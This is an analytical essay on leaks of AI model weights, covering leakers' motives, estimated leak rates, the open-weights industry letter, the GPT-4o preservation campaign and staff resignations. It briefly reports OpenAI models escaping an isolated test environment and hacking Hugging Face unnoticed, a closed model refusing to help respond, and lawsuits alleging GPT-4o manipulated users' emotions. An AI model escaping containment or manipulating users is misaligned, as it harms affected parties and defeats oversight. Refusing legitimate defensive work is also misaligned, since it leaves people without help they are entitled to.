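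The security chief who told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak of Claude Mythos was bound to happen was reasoning in the same way. Whether he was right depends heavily on p. Taylor and Snow estimated that fewer than 0.001% (one in 100,000) of people with access to classified information ever commit treason. At that rate, the chance that a group of 2,000 people would include even one traitor is less than 2% over their whole careers, rather than in one year. But the estimate presumably covers only known traitors, and treason is far more serious than sharing a password.

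The rate was much higher in the Sora case, where about 20 of roughly 300 testers, or one in 15, joined the protest. This is probably far above the usual rate, because the testers were unpaid and had much less to lose than employees. Researchers also know about them only because some of them leaked, and nobody counts the test programmes in which nothing happened. The rate lies somewhere between one in 15 and one in 100,000, depending on whom a company lets in and how it treats them.

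The Sora artists also broke the assumption that people decide independently, since they wrote a letter together and acted on the same day. Suppose that 2,000 people work in 100 teams of 20, that the members of a team always act together, and that each person's yearly chance of leaking is still 1 in 2,000. The average number of leakers stays the same, but there are only 100 independent decisions, so the chance of at least one leak in a given year falls from 63% to about 5%, and each leak involves 20 people. Real companies are somewhere in between, since a shared grievance can spread through a team without persuading everyone.

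### The most likely ranking

Among all deliberate releases and thefts, including those that never become public, money is very probably the most common motive. It ranks first in almost every general sample and accounts for most of the AI cases where the motive is known. Curiosity probably comes next among outsiders, though the evidence is much weaker. Verizon's older study of insiders found a good deal of it, and several AI leakers seem to have enjoyed having something others lacked. Belief in openness probably accounts for between 3% and 40% of the cases that involve either principle or money. The lower half of that range is more plausible, because companies likely miss many thefts.

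The ranking is different for people who spread files that are already public. Presser and wolfram both gave belief in access as a reason, and none of the people known to have passed on leaked weights seems to have asked for money. There are no reliable numbers for this group. Most of the thousands of people who copied LLaMA, Miqu or the Claude Code source never explained themselves, and many probably just wanted to use it.

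Better records would narrow these estimates. Companies could report the thefts they discover internally, including those they never take to court, to a shared database that leaves out victims' names, as Verizon's does. They would also need to report how many people had access and for how long, because the rate of leaking can't be calculated from the number of leaks alone. Public databases could record leakers' motives separately from the harm that followed. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, on the early leak of Stable Diffusion, classifies the risk as intentional, but this refers to the people who made fake pornography, and the entry does not identify a leaker or a motive.

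Identifying the people behind the three most ambiguous leaks would help most in estimating how common the motive is. Mistral presumably knows whom to ask about Miqu, and Meta may be able to identify the applicant whose link was in the LLaMA torrent. NovelAI's intruder may be the only one of the three whose identity nobody knows.

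## Arguments for and against leaking on principle

Leaks on principle are probably a small share of all leaks, but that does not affect whether they are justified. People debating this often shift between authorised open release, whistleblowing and leaking, though an argument that holds for one may not hold for another.

### Open release, whistleblowing and leaking

In an authorised open release, a developer publishes its own weights, as Meta did with Llama 2. The developer chooses the version, can test it first and attaches a licence. A whistleblower gives evidence of wrongdoing to somebody who can act on it, such as a regulator or a journalist, and needs to hand over only enough to prove the wrongdoing. Every leak on principle, however good the reasons for it, is an unauthorised release, which gives the model itself, or a way to use it, to people the developer has not approved.

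Suppose an employee learns that a company has hidden alarming test results. The employee can expose this by giving the results to a regulator. Publishing the model's weights would prove much less, because outsiders would have to repeat the tests, and it would give everyone a model that the employee thinks is dangerous. The Sora artists published a letter of complaint along with a page that gave unauthorised access to the model, and a reader can agree with the letter and still object to the release.

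### Openness as an industry position

In July 2026 support for open-weight models became a mainstream position among technology companies. Nvidia's copy of an open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's page for the letter (2026). They included OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell closed models.

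In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) traces the letter to an incident that month. OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, and OpenAI's staff did not know for several days. Hugging Face tried to use a closed model to deal with the intrusion, but the model refused, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. The companies feared that the government would respond to the hack by restricting open models.

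The signatories argued that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also argued that models would be safer if many outside researchers examined them. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are very hard to trace or reverse.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, replied within days. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access and competition. But he doubted that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards, or that giving everyone powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he said a capable model might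 help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas developing and distributing a defence takes years. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Financial interest explains some of these positions. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn revenue from models that only they can offer. Companies also do not always practice what they endorse. Meta signed the letter three months after releasing its first closed model, Muse Spark, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

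The letter concerned what developers may do with their own models, and signing it did not endorse any leak. The signatories described "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" as a legitimate concern for the law to address. Meta, Mistral and OpenAI had all suffered leaks themselves. Featherless, which hosts the leaked Miqu, also signed, but that does not commit it to approving of the leak. The letter does change the position of anyone who believes in openness and is thinking of leaking, because they can now work for, buy from or lobby alongside hundreds of companies that publicly share that belief.

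### Outside scrutiny and research

The best argument for leaking is that companies make mistakes they cannot see or will not admit. The signatories wrote that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and the Hugging Face hack showed that insiders can miss failures too. If a company does not let any outsiders examine a model that millions of people use, a leak may be the only way for independent researchers to study it properly.

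But outsiders could not have learned about that hack from the weights. They would have needed OpenAI's records of what its models did during the test, which a whistleblower could supply without releasing a model. Weights can help answer other questions, such as how training produced a harmful habit or whether a safeguard is easy to remove. Researchers can answer many of these with open-weight models, as they did after the release of DeepSeek R1.

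The case for leaking is stronger when the question is about one particular closed model, such as GPT-4o. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that seven lawsuits in November 2025 accused the model of manipulating users' emotions over long conversations. Studying other models cannot settle what GPT-4o did. But a court can order a company to give experts access, and a developer can let researchers alter a model on its own computers. Either would provide most of the scientific benefit without a public copy. Academics might also hesitate to publish work based on a stolen file, and would have no official copy to check it against.

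### Power in a few companies

A few companies decide who may use the strongest models. Anthropic alone chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos, for example. The letter's signatories warned that relying on a small number of closed models creates single points of failure. Supporters of openness could also object that these companies are unelected.

A leak would spread that power unevenly. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, far too much for an ordinary home computer, so other companies and governments would be best able to use it. Amodei worries most that authoritarian governments will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He therefore supports limits on chip sales to China and a crackdown on the industrial-scale copying of models through their answers. A leak would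 give such a government a leading American model without the chip purchases or the copying.

A leak also does not give the public the chips, data and engineers that let a company train the next model. NovelAI, for example, later sold much better models than the one that leaked. The LLaMA leak was at most one cause of Meta's later openness. Competition law or support for open developers would probably have a more lasting effect on concentrated power than one stolen model.

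### Models trained on the public's work

Wolfram, who published merges of Miqu, defended them by arguing that companies build models from the public's work. The complaint about training has support from inside the industry. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that a former OpenAI researcher had accused the company of breaking copyright law when it trained its models. The researcher was able to make this accusation publicly without releasing a model.

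Some GPT-4o users make a different claim to ownership. In her petition *Open Source GPT-4o* (Damore, 2025), Jacqui Damore describes the campaign as "reclaiming ownership of what we co-created". Users did help shape their own conversations with the model, but this is a better argument for letting them export those conversations than for releasing the weights to everyone.

The weakness in both claims is that, even if the public is owed something, the leaker decides what to give without asking the people who are owed it. The NovelAI leak, for instance, gave nothing to the illustrators who had objected to the model. An author might prefer a fee, or the removal of their books from the training data. Leaked weights also contain whatever the model learned from private individuals' data, and those individuals have even less reason to want copies to spread.

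### What a leaker cannot take back

A company can publish a closed model later, but nobody can withdraw a model once it is published. The Decoder reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open-weight models. AISI also recognised their benefits, including that a supplier cannot change or shut down a model that users host themselves.

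Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards, and some models have few to begin with. The nonprofit SaferAI gave the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an example. The Firefox browser's developers publish security fixes before every user has received the update. GLM-5.3, a newer version of the same model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use the model too, but they also have to get the repaired software onto every user's computer in time. This supports Amodei's doubt that wide access automatically favours defence.

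These dangers also apply to authorised open releases, so on their own they don't show that leaking is worse. But before an authorised release, a developer can test the model, remove dangerous material from its training data or decide against releasing it. A leaker publishes whatever version they could copy, which may be unfinished or lack the safety training that customers' versions have. LLaMA, a base model for researchers, reached the public without that training.

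Leaks may also lead companies to trust fewer outsiders. Stella Biderman made this objection when LLaMA leaked, and after the Sora protest even testers who had not joined it lost access, at least for a while. Stability AI, however, at first loosened access to SDXL 0.9 after it leaked. Nobody seems to have measured whether companies share less with researchers or artists over the long term. The argument is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for the argument that leaked copies cannot be recalled.

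### One person deciding for everyone

Leaking also puts the decision in the hands of whoever is most willing to act. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that 100 people have a copy. Each of them judges the matter independently and has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would be beneficial. If everyone who reaches that conclusion acts on it, the chance that somebody publishes is

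1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Suppose 100 people could each leak a model, and each had a 2% chance of wrongly deciding to. About 98 would be expected to judge correctly, but one mistake is enough for the model to be published. If each would-be leaker first had to convince one colleague with the same chance of error, the chance of publication would fall to about 4%. Real colleagues influence each other, so a second opinion would reduce the risk by less than this, but it would still help. Connor Leahy sought objections before the planned release of his copy of GPT-2, and the responses persuaded him not to release it.

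Defenders of leaking can reply that a company also decides for everyone, and has a financial interest in the outcome. That is true, and the same problem applies to developers. If ten companies could each publish a dangerous model, the least cautious one determines whether it is published. This is a good reason to want outside rules on releases, such as the tests that Amodei proposed, but not to let every employee with access decide alone as well.

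### Whether good open models weaken the motive

In March 2023 hobbyists had almost no alternative to LLaMA that was as good, but by December 2026 anyone could download a model only a few months behind the best commercial ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models with an index that scores models from different years on the same scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and Fable's predecessor had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

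The measured gap between open-weight and frontier models depends on what the tests cover. Epoch AI puts the gap in hacking ability at about twice Raschka's overall figure. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a somewhat smaller gap than Epoch AI did, down from a range of 6–10 months through most of 2025.

| Measured by | When | What the tests covered | Open-weight models behind by |
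|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general ability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general ability | 4 months |
| AISI | mid-2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general ability | about 3 months (Kimi), 6 months (Ergo) |

The gap also grows between releases. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, though neither company had changed anything. All these figures compare models that the public can use, but Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which an employee might be able to leak.

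Leaking a closed model is less worthwhile when a comparable one will soon be lawfully available. If the wait is three months, a leak gives both the public and attackers about three months of extra use, but the leaker's legal risk and the damage to trust stay the same. This may be one reason none of the known leaks since July 2024 has involved a model's weights. Better security and the habit of giving partners hosted access instead of files could also explain it.

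Good open models mostly weaken the desire for a capable free model. They do less to deter someone who thinks restricting any model is wrong, or who wants a particular model. Restriction could strengthen the motive of people who object to it on principle, especially if a company shares its strongest model only with chosen partners and leaves out an organisation that needs it for defence. Open models also lag furthest behind restricted ones in hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos, so the models that believers in openness have most reason to resent not having are also the ones whose release would do the most damage. The only known leak of such a model does not confirm that restriction drives people to leak on principle, because the Discord group that gained access to Mythos said it was curious.

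A government ban on open-weight models could have a similar effect, because it would remove lawful alternatives to leaked models and give people who believe in openness a new grievance. According to Perrigo, Axios reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on the top Chinese models.

### The campaign for GPT-4o

Some users wanted GPT-4o specifically and would not accept a substitute. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, then restored it within days, after users protested. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* gives 13 February 2026 as the date it left ChatGPT for good, though developers could still use it through the API. OpenAI said it removed the model because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Campaigners replied that ChatGPT had been automatically switching people to newer models.

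Many users valued GPT-4o's conversational style, and some autistic users relied on it to sort out their feelings and put them into words. 量子位 reported that a petition to keep it in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures by 11 October. Petitions for the weights drew far fewer. Damore's had 1,966 signatures, and another, apparently called *Save GPT-4o*, had 472 and asked for a release for non-commercial research. The #keep4o community demanded a text-only version. In late July a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation asked for the March 2025 version under a permissive licence, arguing that OpenAI itself had rated the model's hacking, biological and autonomy risks as low. If OpenAI would not decide on a release, the coalition wanted it at least to promise publicly not to delete the weights. By October OpenAI had not responded.

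No leak of GPT-4o's weights is publicly known, and nothing suggests that any of the petitions led to an attempt. The campaigners have a strong motive but no access to the weights. They have sought a lawful release through petitions, a vigil outside OpenAI's offices and proposals for a licence. Some have tried to build their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Damore promised guides to building substitutes, one of them based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3. The demand has also attracted jokes, such as AlphaNeural's *GPT 4o*, a copy of a spoof model page. It contains no weights and warns that supposed leaks of leading models may carry malicious software.

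The pressure may increase soon. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from the API in January 2027. An employee who sympathised with the campaign would then have a better argument than most leakers, because the model is old, stronger open-weight models are already public, and publishing it might be the only way for users to keep it.

A serious argument against leaking GPT-4o is that a private copy might harm some of the people most attached to it. In September 2025 users found that OpenAI was sending some emotional conversations to a different model, which the company described as a safety measure. A private copy would have no such measure. Anthropic took a middle course in November 2025, when it promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. A similar promise from OpenAI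 would meet the coalition's fallback demand without any release, though users still could not talk to the model.

### Staff who resigned and spoke out

In autumn 2026 several people who objected to AI companies' conduct left their jobs and stated their objections publicly, without leaking a model. One was Jacob Coxon, who announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. He believed the companies cared more about beating each other than about acting responsibly.

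He gave up his Anthropic shares to say this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left after four months, two months before they would have vested. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. According to Fortune (2026), a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. The timing and the public mood evidently mattered as well as the message. Presser's announcement of his LLaMA download tool had drawn far fewer views than either post, so someone who wants attention for a complaint no longer needs to release a model to get it.

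David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, published his criticism in The Atlantic on 3 October. He thought AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

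Both men thought companies were moving too fast. Leaking a model's weights would have made that worse, so their complaint gave them no reason to do it. Their view is almost the opposite of the belief that AI should be open, although either can set an employee against a company.

Speaking out has limits. Axios called Coxon a whistleblower, but he had no specific wrongdoing to report. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety and was warning about what competition might lead it to do. Robinson described a culture, but outsiders could not check his account against internal documents. An employee who has evidence of lawbreaking can include it in a confidential report to the authorities, even if it could not appear in a public essay.

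Staff can find it hard to know what a company will allow. Bot Mutiny also relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Their motives do not seem to be public, and there is no sign that the information included a model. TechCrunch reported no connection between their departure and Robinson's.
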